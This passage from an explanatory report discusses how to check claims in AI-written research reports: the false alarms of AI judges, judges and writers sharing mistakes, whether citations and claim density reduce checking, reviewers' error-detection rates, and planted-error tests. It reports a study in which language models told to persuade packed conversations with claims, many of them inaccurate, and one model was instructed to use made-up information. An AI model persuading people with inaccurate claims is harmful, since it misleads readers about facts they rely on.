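| Right claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flagged claims are wrong, so a reviewer who deleted them all would also remove 19 correct claims. The flags are still very useful for choosing which claims to check. Checking all 27 at six minutes each takes 2 hours 42 minutes and finds eight errors, if the reviewer judges them correctly. Checking 40 random claims takes four hours and finds two errors on average. The judge's accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 95% it would get by passing every claim.

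The result depends heavily on false alarms, because far more claims are right than wrong. The next table applies the error rates of the judges above to the same report.

| Judge | Errors flagged | False alarms | Hours to check all flags | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 8.0 | 19 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 7.5 | 22 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Jev | 7.7 | 35 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
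| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6 | 51 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-Researcher | 2.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 7.8 |

Astra leaves the fewest errors, but the claims it flags would take nearly six hours to check. With only four hours, the reviewer would have to start with the most important ones and might not reach the rest. The table is a rough guide because these rates come from test sets where about 40% of claims were unsupported, and a judge may do better or worse on a real report.

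With the assumed judge, the reviewer has 78 minutes left, enough to check a random sample of 13 of the 173 passed claims. This sample has an 85% chance of missing both remaining errors. A clean result would be weak reassurance, since by the earlier arithmetic it is compatible with as many as 34 errors among the passed claims. The sample is also far too small to confirm that the judge catches 80% of errors.

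### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

The 80% figure may not hold if the judge and the writer tend to make the same mistakes. A model that misread a passage while writing may misread it again while judging, especially if the same model does both jobs. A different model can also go wrong if it reads the same unreliable page, or if its search misses the same correction. Suppose the judge passes every error that it shares with the writer and still flags 80% of the others:

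| Errors shared with the writer | Errors flagged | Claims flagged | Errors among the passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8 | 27 | 2 of 173 |
| 5 of 10 | 4 | 23 | 6 of 177 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 19 | 10 of 181 |

The number of flags hardly changes, so it gives the reviewer little warning. In the bottom row, 5.5% of the passed claims are wrong, compared with 5% of all claims in the report, so the screen does slightly worse than choosing claims at random.

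No study described here measures how many mistakes a writer and its judge share. The closest evidence is from two judges, Jev and Astra, which were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 22. Astra caught 86% of unsupported claims overall, but only 22 of the 46 (48%) that Jev passed. A second judge, even one made by a different company, therefore adds much less protection than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

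Some of those shared mistakes may come from faulty human labels, since two judges that are both right will both appear wrong when the label is wrong. When Huang and colleagues re-examined DeepFact-Eval's apparent errors on two older test sets, they attributed most of them to ambiguous or mistaken labels. Correcting for this raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on one set and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. Hard claims that mislead both judges would also produce shared mistakes.

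People can also make the same mistakes as the software. In the *DeepFact* test with known answers, the expert and the agent were both wrong in 11% of cases, and the expert corrected none of those errors after reading the agent's reasoning.

It helps if the judge comes from a different company than the writer, runs its own searches, and doesn't see the writer's reasoning. Running the same judge several times mainly removes random slips, because a consistent misreading will recur. The only direct way to check for mistakes the judge and writer share is to have a person read some of the claims the judge passed. Those human verdicts can also be used to correct the judge's error rate, as described earlier.

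### What to automate

Software can do the checks that have a definite answer: testing links, looking up references in databases, confirming that quoted words appear in the source, and keeping the reference list consistent. A person needs to look only at the failures and the links marked unknown. Passing these checks should never count as evidence that a claim is right.

People should use a judge's verdicts only to decide the order in which they read the claims. They should not delete a claim because a judge flagged it, or describe it as checked because a judge passed it. Running a cheap support judge on the whole bus report costs 15 cents, which is worthwhile even if the judge is often wrong. A judge that searches the literature makes more sense for uncited claims, because there is no cited page to check them against, and for claims that depend on one doubtful source. Running DeepFact-Eval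 on the 40 uncited claims would cost about $46.

People should check the key claims themselves, regardless of the AI judge's verdict, and when a claim combines several sources, they should read those sources in full. They also have to deal with sources the software couldn't open and look for important omissions, which AI judges often miss. In the bus report, checking 20 key claims at six minutes each would take two hours. Opening ten unknown links would take another five minutes, leaving time for 19 more claims. The reviewer might use 12 of those checks on the most serious flags and seven on randomly chosen claims that the judge passed. Many of the 27 flags would then go unchecked, and the reviewer should list them for whoever relies on the report.

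## Whether many claims and citations make readers check less

Even with a plan for all four hours, the reviewer of the bus report might stop early or read less sceptically, because a report with 160 footnotes can look as though someone has already checked it. Researchers have tested parts of this worry: whether citations raise trust, whether five raise it more than one does, whether longer or more fact-filled text is more convincing, and whether any of this reduces checking.

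Their studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings of how trustworthy an answer seems | Whether the reader would act on it |
| Belief | The reader's opinion or final answer | Whether the claim deserved belief |
| Checking | Hovering over a link, opening it, or time spent | Whether the reader noticed a problem |
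| Error detection | Share of wrong answers the reader rejects | Whether the reader also rejects right ones |

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. One of these can change without the others. For example, in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who knew more about chatbots did not check its answers more often. They were still more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they judged the evidence better.

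### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to this question. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a website, which replied with up to three sentences from GPT-4. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer and rated every answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Of the people who saw citations, 110 got links to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and the other 87 got random links from earlier participants' questions.

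| Citations per answer | Average trust | People who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.73 | – |
| 1 | 8.10 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| 5 | 8.17 | 59 of 101 (58%) |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points. Four more added less than 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the full results are less clear. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. That puts random citations only 0.13 points above no citations, and the paper doesn't report whether that gap could be due to chance. Trust averaged 7.55 when people checked a random citation and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could also be due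 to chance. Random citations may therefore raise trust a little, but probably only when people don't check them.

The results are also less precise than they appear. Each person gave about ten ratings, but the researchers analysed all 3,040 as if each came from a different person. Someone who gives one high rating will tend to give others. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.3, the margins of error would be almost twice as wide, by the formula given earlier for claims that share a source. The gain in trust from relevant citations would still be distinguishable from zero, but the loss from random ones would not. It would also remain possible that going from one citation to five adds as much trust as going from none to one.

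*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence on wrong links. In this large experiment, links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, raised people's trust in AI search results.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects among 5,151 American adults. Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. Some screenshots showed source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence or both, and others showed neither. The type of label accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the label made no detectable difference to trust.

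The same experiment shows that people can detect little just by reading. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to take a blood pressure drug at five times the usual starting dose. On a five-point scale, people gave wrong answers an average accuracy rating of 3.63 and right answers 3.78. The group that saw source icons with a sentence on how far the sources agreed gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge accuracy, even though the answers were screenshots and nobody could open the sources.

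### When sources help people reject wrong answers

Citations can also make people less likely to accept errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system, which was wrong half of the time, before giving their final answers. The system's answers came with three links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither.

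| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes spent when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to its answers cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. Without links, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions had plausible wrong answers, and adding links reversed this. When Theta did give an explanation, links cut agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

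But when Theta was wrong, links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43, although more than two thirds of those answers were wrong. Judged by confidence alone, the links would have appeared to do harm.

Most people never looked at the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no links at all, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. These are the shares who answered correctly when Theta was wrong:

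| Situation | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Theta gave no links | 19.5% |
| Theta gave links and the person opened none | 24.2% |
| Theta gave links and the person opened at least one | 37.0% |

People who opened a link did best, but 63% of them still gave the wrong answer. They also took about twice as long as people who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of the advantage may come from the kind of person who opens them. People who had links but opened none did slightly better than people without links, which the content of the pages can't explain. Some may have already known the answer and seen no need to look.

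The links were also better than those in many AI-written reports. All were real and relevant, and the linked pages were generally accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments largely agree on ratings. In Ding and colleagues' study, citations raised trust, and in Kim and colleagues' study, links raised confidence. The favourable result concerns people's final answers, which the other experiments on citations and trust did not test in this way.

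The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between two answers, and the linked pages usually showed which was right. Ding and colleagues' participants asked whatever they liked and didn't have to make a decision. When they hovered over a citation, they saw its web address, which could be enough to tell that a link was irrelevant but not that the answer was wrong.

A simple model can reconcile the two results. Citations can affect readers in two ways: by making a claim look well supported, and by giving readers a means of finding out that it isn't. Suppose that citations make people who don't open them accept s percentage points more wrong claims, and make people who do open them accept g points fewer. If readers open the source for a share c of the wrong claims, then:

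change in wrong claims accepted = (1 − c) × s − c × g

Citations reduce errors only if c is greater than s ÷ (s + g). If s is 5 and g is 20, for example, readers have to open the sources for more than 20% of the wrong claims. At 26%, they would accept 1.5 percentage points fewer wrong claims than they would without citations, and at 10%, 2.5 points more.

These values of s and g are invented. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, g was roughly 18 and s was, if anything, below zero, so links helped no matter how few people opened them. s could well be higher for a polished report whose reader assumes that an editor has already checked the footnotes. None of the experiments described here measured s for links that lead to the wrong page.

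### How often people open sources

The rate of checking matters in the model, and most studies find that it is low. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students ask questions of nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The instructions didn't mention references. The students hovered over and opened references most often in ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from systems with poor references.

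| Study | Readers | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people online | Hovering to see the address | 10% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Opening a reference | At most about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | 308 people online | Opening a link | 26% of answers with links |
| Kim and colleagues, earlier study | 16 people thinking aloud | Opening a link | 64% |

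The last two rows show how much the rate depends on the setting. In the earlier study, participants used ChatGPT itself instead of prepared answers and explained their thinking aloud to a researcher as they worked. Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud may have changed participants' behavior. A reviewer who has to account for each verdict may similarly open more sources than someone reading alone, though this comparison can't prove it.

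People appear more careful in surveys. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Eight interviewees gave differing views on how many sources an answer needs, from one credible source to at least ten good ones. One admitted that being in a rush would probably be enough reason not to check.

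In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, so the true share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%. The peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) usually paid little attention to citations, but several had recently become more alert to bad ones as AI-generated references became more common. Neither study shows whether a longer reference list makes reviewers check less.

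### Whether more citations reduce checking

Two findings suggest, but don't prove, that citations make people check less. Citations raise trust, and people with more trust check less. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to compare an answer with other sources, especially sources that weren't AI systems. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

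The conclusion still doesn't follow, because both findings about checking compare people or answers that already differed in trust. A sceptical person may check more and trust less regardless of how many citations there are. Adding a citation also makes checking easier, which could increase checking more than any added trust reduces it.

In the direct comparison, people who saw more citations were more likely to check them. Of those who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but some of the checks may have been accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over a row of five numbers than a single one. Five links also offer more chances to find something interesting, which may have led more people to check.

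More people checking doesn't mean that they checked a larger share of the citations. A quarter of the one-citation group checked something, so three quarters checked nothing. If every citation in the five-citation group had been equally likely to attract a check, independently of the others, the share checking something would have been:

1 − 0.75^5 = 76%

The actual figure was 58%. The gap is consistent with each citation getting less attention, but doesn't prove it, because checks cluster among the same few people. For a reviewer, the share of citations checked matters more than whether they checked any. Someone who opens 15 of 160 citations has done more work than someone who opens ten of 20, but has checked 9% of them instead of half.

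People in the experiment checked about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning, so there was no sign of fatigue, although 17 minutes is a short session. People who checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers less, perhaps because they didn't notice that its address was irrelevant or because they treated it as a single mistake.

### Longer text and more claims

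The largest body of evidence on the number of claims concerns political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. The models made 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's opinions afterwards, on a 0 to 100 scale, with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

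The researchers tried eight instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with an additional shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

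The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. An AI system rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table includes updated estimates from a later manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its last column multiplies the number of claims by the share rated inaccurate.

| Condition | Claims per conversation | Rated inaccurate | Inaccurate claims |
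|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts | More than 25 | 38% | More than 9 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other instructions | Fewer than 10 | 22% | About 2 at most |
| Most persuasive combination of methods | 22.5 | 30% | About 7 |
| Average condition | 5.6 | 16% | About 1 |

People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of information rather than by the false claims that came with it. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

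These results should be applied to reports with caution. Hackenburg and colleagues' "information density" counts claims per conversation, not per 1,000 words, so a longer conversation can score higher even if each message contains no more facts. They also randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may choose better arguments as well as more of them. The figure of 0.3 points per claim can't hold for a long report either, since 200 claims would then move opinions by 60 points.

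Readers of a report also can't get answers to their objections, as they could in a conversation. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about a third less than a conversation with the same model. The researchers measured what people believed, not whether they checked anything. The experiments give reason to expect that a claim-heavy report will be more convincing, and possibly less accurate if its writer set out to persuade, but they can't show that its readers will open fewer sources.

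Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people were more confident in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate.

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing whether extra text reduces checking, because Theta's explanations turned one-sentence answers into paragraphs of up to 180 words. People opened links for 28% of the answers without an explanation and about 24% of those with one, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected fewer wrong answers when these came with an explanation. When there were no links, they rejected 17% of wrong answers with an explanation and 22% of those without one, so the extra text made errors harder to catch even when people had no sources to open.

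Extra claims can also expose an error. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Reviewers of a dense report similarly have more figures to compare, but they have to notice the mismatch, which is harder when the two figures are 20 pages apart.

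### An experiment on full reports

None of the studies described here varied the claim density of a full report and measured how much reviewers checked. Most tested members of the public on short answers or conversations, and participants often lost nothing by being wrong. An editor responsible for a report has more reason to check, but also has far more claims to get through. A fixed budget covers a smaller share of a longer report, but it is unknown whether reviewers also put in less effort because the report looks thorough.

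Until someone finds out whether many claims and citations make readers check less, reviewers can guard against the possibility with little effort. If they choose the key claims and draw the random sample before reading the footnotes, an impressive reference list can't influence how many checks they do. They can also count the sources they open, which is a better record than a feeling of having checked thoroughly, since sources can raise confidence even among people who don't use them well.

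An experiment to settle the question would need at least three versions of the same report:

| Version | Words | Checkable claims | Claims per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sparse | 2,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Short and dense | 2,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Long and sparse | 4,000 | 100 | 25 |

Comparing the two short versions would show the effect of packing more claims into the same space. Comparing the two versions with 100 claims would show whether the amount of surrounding text matters. To test citations separately, the researchers could give half the reviewers one citation per claim and the other half three.

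Every version should contain the same key claims, the same sources for them and the same five errors, planted to see whether reviewers find them. All the added claims should be true. Otherwise, reviewers of the denser version might find more errors simply because it has more. The participants should be people who review reports for a living. The researchers should separately record how far reviewers trust the report, whether they would approve its recommendation, which sources they open and for how long, and which errors they report. They should also count the correct claims that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected every claim would catch all five errors.

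With a one-hour limit, reviewers of the longer or denser versions will probably check a smaller share of the claims even if they work just as hard. Half of the reviewers should therefore have a fixed hour, and the other half should work for the same hourly pay until they are satisfied.

The experiment would be large but affordable. If reviewers find 50% of the planted errors in one version and 40% in another, it would need about 140 reviewers per version, or 420 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes five errors per version and a correlation of 0.2 between one reviewer's results on different errors. If reviewers averaged an hour each at $30, their pay would total $12,600.

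The reviewers who choose when to stop would provide the clearest answer. If they open fewer sources in the dense version than in the sparse one, or stop sooner, the density has made them check less. If they open just as many, they have put in the same effort, and their coverage is lower only because the dense version has more to check.

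## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

The number of sources a reviewer opens measures effort, but a reviewer can open the right page and still approve a wrong claim. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that a reviewer recognises as wrong when checking them. Most of the sampling arithmetic so far is based on an assumed detection rate of 100%.

Suppose the reviewer of the bus report checks 40 of the 200 claims at random and catches 60% of the wrong ones, which is about what specialists managed in an experiment described below. Each wrong claim has a 20% chance of being in the sample and a 60% chance of being caught if it is there, or 12% overall. The sample then looks clean much more often:

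| Wrong claims in the report | Clean sample, reviewer catches every error | Clean sample, reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 77% |
| 5 | 32% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 7% |

If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors in the claims they check, 40 checks are worth about as much as 24 checks by someone who misses nothing. At 95% confidence, a clean sample is then compatible with as many as 22 errors in the report, instead of 12. In the earlier example, where a report with four errors was acceptable and one with 20 was not, the probability that the report is acceptable after a clean sample falls from 98% to 89%.

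Reviewers can't work out their detection rate from their own results, because they don't know how many errors they missed. They need a test with known answers, such as a text with planted errors, which are mistakes someone has added deliberately.

### What specialists missed in AI-written reports

Huang and colleagues ran such a test while building *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their speciality, which AI agents answered with reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students judged about 40 claims per report. Roughly a quarter of these were hidden test claims, and the students knew that they had to pass the hidden tests to receive full payment.

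Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Their detection rate could be higher or lower than that, because 120 of the claims were false and 23 were true. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" without opening a source would have scored 84%. The experts made 56 mistakes. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they missed 33 of the planted errors, and they may have missed as many as 56. Their detection rate was therefore between 53% and 73%. There were 15 reports, three per expert, so the result seems to come from only five people.

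The experts then went through three more rounds, in which they compared their verdicts with the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI agents:

| Round | Evidence the expert saw | Claims needing the expert's attention | Test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The expert's own research | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | A general-purpose agent's | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval's, with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85–86% |
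| 3 | DeepFact-Eval's, with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The experts saw the same claims again in later rounds, so some of the gain could come simply from looking again. No comparison group reconsidered its verdicts without the agents' evidence. In round 1, the experts corrected none of the mistakes they shared with the agent, but this is weak evidence that a second look alone achieves little, because the procedure sent them back to claims where the agent disagreed with them. They may never have looked at the shared mistakes again.

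The 30-point gain therefore came from a combination of better evidence, extra time and a list of claims worth reconsidering. For a reviewer who reads one AI system's evidence once, the round 1 figure of 80.4% is more realistic than 90.9%.

### What journal peer reviewers missed

Medical journals tested their reviewers this way long before AI-written reports existed. In a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33%. Reviewers also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the paper with the lowest average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

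In an earlier experiment with a similar result, researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports commented on about two of them on average.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. In the BMJ trial, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A reviewer may therefore almost never catch a certain kind of error, even if their average detection rate is much higher.

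Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, but both had only small effects. Cochrane, which summarises medical research, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

These rates are lower than those in *DeepFact*, but the task was different. The BMJ reviewers had to decide for themselves what to examine in a whole manuscript, while the specialists had to give a verdict on each claim in a list. A peer reviewer may also notice an error without reporting it. The comparison is a reason not to treat a general expert review as a substitute for checking claims, though it doesn't prove that a claim list improves detection.

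### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the same effect occurs when reviewers check claims, they will catch a smaller share of the errors in a report with few errors than in one with many.

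The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Suppose a reviewer gives each claim a suspicion score, and wrong claims score two standard deviations higher than right ones on average. If the reviewer flags everything above the midpoint, they catch 84% of wrong claims and flag 16% of right ones. If errors seem rare and the reviewer raises the threshold by three quarters of a standard deviation, they catch only 60% of wrong claims and flag 4% of right ones, even though they are just as good at telling the two apart.

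Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. Thresholds rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

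#### Evidence from text

The evidence on text is mixed. In one experiment, people handled 300 messages in a simulated office email task, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik and colleagues showed people news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever type was less common.

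*The news we use* (2026), a review of such research, also describes a study by Altay and colleagues in which the share of fake headlines ranged from 17% to 83%. The share had no effect on how well people told real headlines from fake ones. The two headline studies don't necessarily conflict, since people can become more reluctant to call a headline false without getting worse at telling real from fake.

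Studies of people judging whether documents are relevant to a topic give less support. *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour* compared sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. People made the most mistakes at 90%, and the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant.

*Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) found a contrary result. People judged the same documents relevant 42% of the time when the other documents in the set were chosen for likely relevance, and 54% of the time when they were chosen at random or because a program was uncertain about them. People were apparently more willing to call a document relevant when relevant documents were scarcer.

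Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which people who got no feedback broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Report reviewers seldom learn right away whether a verdict was correct, so the prevalence effect could be weak or even reversed for them. None of these experiments asked people to compare claims with cited sources.

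In Huang and colleagues' test, about 41% of the claims the experts checked were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors. If the prevalence effect applies to claims, the same experts would miss a larger share of the errors in a report with an error rate of 5%.

The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to counteract. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in visual search, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. This remedy also increased false alarms.

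#### Fatigue

Huang and colleagues noticed in a pilot that people checked the first several claims attentively and then got worse as the session went on, but they don't give figures. Ding and colleagues found no such decline in the short sessions of their citation experiment, described earlier.

The other evidence comes from visual tasks. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Older research on vigilance, or watching for rare signals, also found that people miss them more often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A reviewer can also reread a page, so the vigilance results may overstate how often reviewers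 miss errors.

Checking claims in random order at least prevents fatigue from always affecting the last chapter. The next morning, a reviewer can also recheck a few claims from the end of the session.

### How to plant errors

Someone other than the reviewer has to plant the errors. They should start with claims they have already confirmed, because changing a claim that was already wrong could accidentally correct it. Realistic errors resemble those that AI agents actually make. Huang and colleagues drew up a list of such errors from their pilot and then altered real sentences to match. These examples are simplified:

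| Kind of error | Original claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Credits one finding to Guo and colleagues and another to Forsberg and colleagues | Swaps the two |
| Wrong number | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 |
| Lost qualification | Persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores | It was the primary factor |

In the bus report, the person planting errors might change "cut fuel costs by 40%" to "cut running costs by 40%". They should avoid figures that appear elsewhere in the report, or change every copy, because a contradiction would let the reviewer find the error without opening the source. The planted errors should also vary in difficulty. Reversed conclusions and implausible numbers are easy to catch, so a test that uses only these will underestimate how many errors the reviewer misses.

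Reviewers shouldn't already know the text that the errors are added to. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes an exercise in which trainee doctors reviewed papers from 2004 to 2007, which they were unlikely to have read. The researchers put ten errors into each paper and kept a full list of them.

#### How many to use

A handful of planted errors gives only a rough detection rate. If the reviewer catches 60% of them, the 95% confidence intervals are:

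| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

At six minutes each, ten planted errors take an hour to check, which is a quarter of the time allotted to the bus report. An organisation that reviews many reports can instead plant five errors in each of ten reports and combine the results for each reviewer. That gives 50 planted errors without putting too many in any one report.

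If the reviewer is checking only a sample of the claims, the planted errors have to be in that sample. If ten errors were scattered through all 200 claims, only about two would land in a sample of 40, and the reviewer would miss most of the others because they never looked at them.

#### Hiding and removing them

The altered sentences should keep their style and footnotes and be mixed randomly among the other claims. Reviewers should know that some of their work will contain tests, but not when, how many or where. This is fairer than keeping the tests secret, though it may make people more careful than usual. A colleague should also recheck the claims reviewers flag, to count the false alarms.

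It is safest to plant errors only in a copy of the report. After the reviewer checks the copy, someone transfers the corrections of real errors to the untouched original. Before publication, that person searches the final version for every altered sentence on the list.

The reviewer should then see the answers, partly because the test may contain mistakes. About a month after the last round, Huang and colleagues showed the experts how the test claims were made. The experts agreed with the intended verdict on all but one claim (99.3%).

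### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose a reviewer checks the whole bus report and finds six of ten planted errors and nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the nine are 60% of the total:

total real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

About six real errors therefore remain. With only ten planted errors, the detection rate could be from 26% to 88%, so the total number of real errors could be between 10 and 34.

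The estimate is too low if the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real errors, the nine found imply a total of about 23. The estimate is too high if some of the nine weren't errors. If two are correct claims, it falls to about 12.

It also covers only the claims the reviewer checked. If the reviewer finds three real errors in a random sample of 40 claims, a 60% detection rate implies five errors in the sample and 25 in the whole report. If the reviewer had caught every error in the sample, the estimate for the whole report would be 15.

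#### Using two reviewers

Two reviewers can make an estimate without planted errors. Suppose both check all 200 claims, and Ana finds eight errors, Ben finds six, and four are on both lists. Ben found four of Ana's eight, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. His six are then about half of the total:

total errors = Ana's errors × Ben's errors ÷ errors both found = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

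Together the reviewers found ten different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 16 with three errors in common and just under ten with five. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

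The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. For example, a report might have ten easy errors, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer would find nine errors, with 6.5 in common. The formula would give an estimate of about 12 errors in total, although the report has 20.

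The overlap is also too large if the reviewers confer or use the same AI judge. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second reviewer from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. The overlap is too small if Ana concentrates on numbers and Ben on quotations, because they will find different errors, and the formula will then overestimate the total.

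Both reviewers therefore need to check the same claims separately, and someone has to confirm that the errors they report are real and identify which ones both reviewers found. Neither method can count errors that the reviewers could not have found, such as a false claim that matches its source.

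## Making authors do more of the checking

The methods so far leave the checking to readers. An author can add a claim to a report with almost no effort, especially if an agent writes it, but each reader who wants to be sure of that claim has to check it from scratch.

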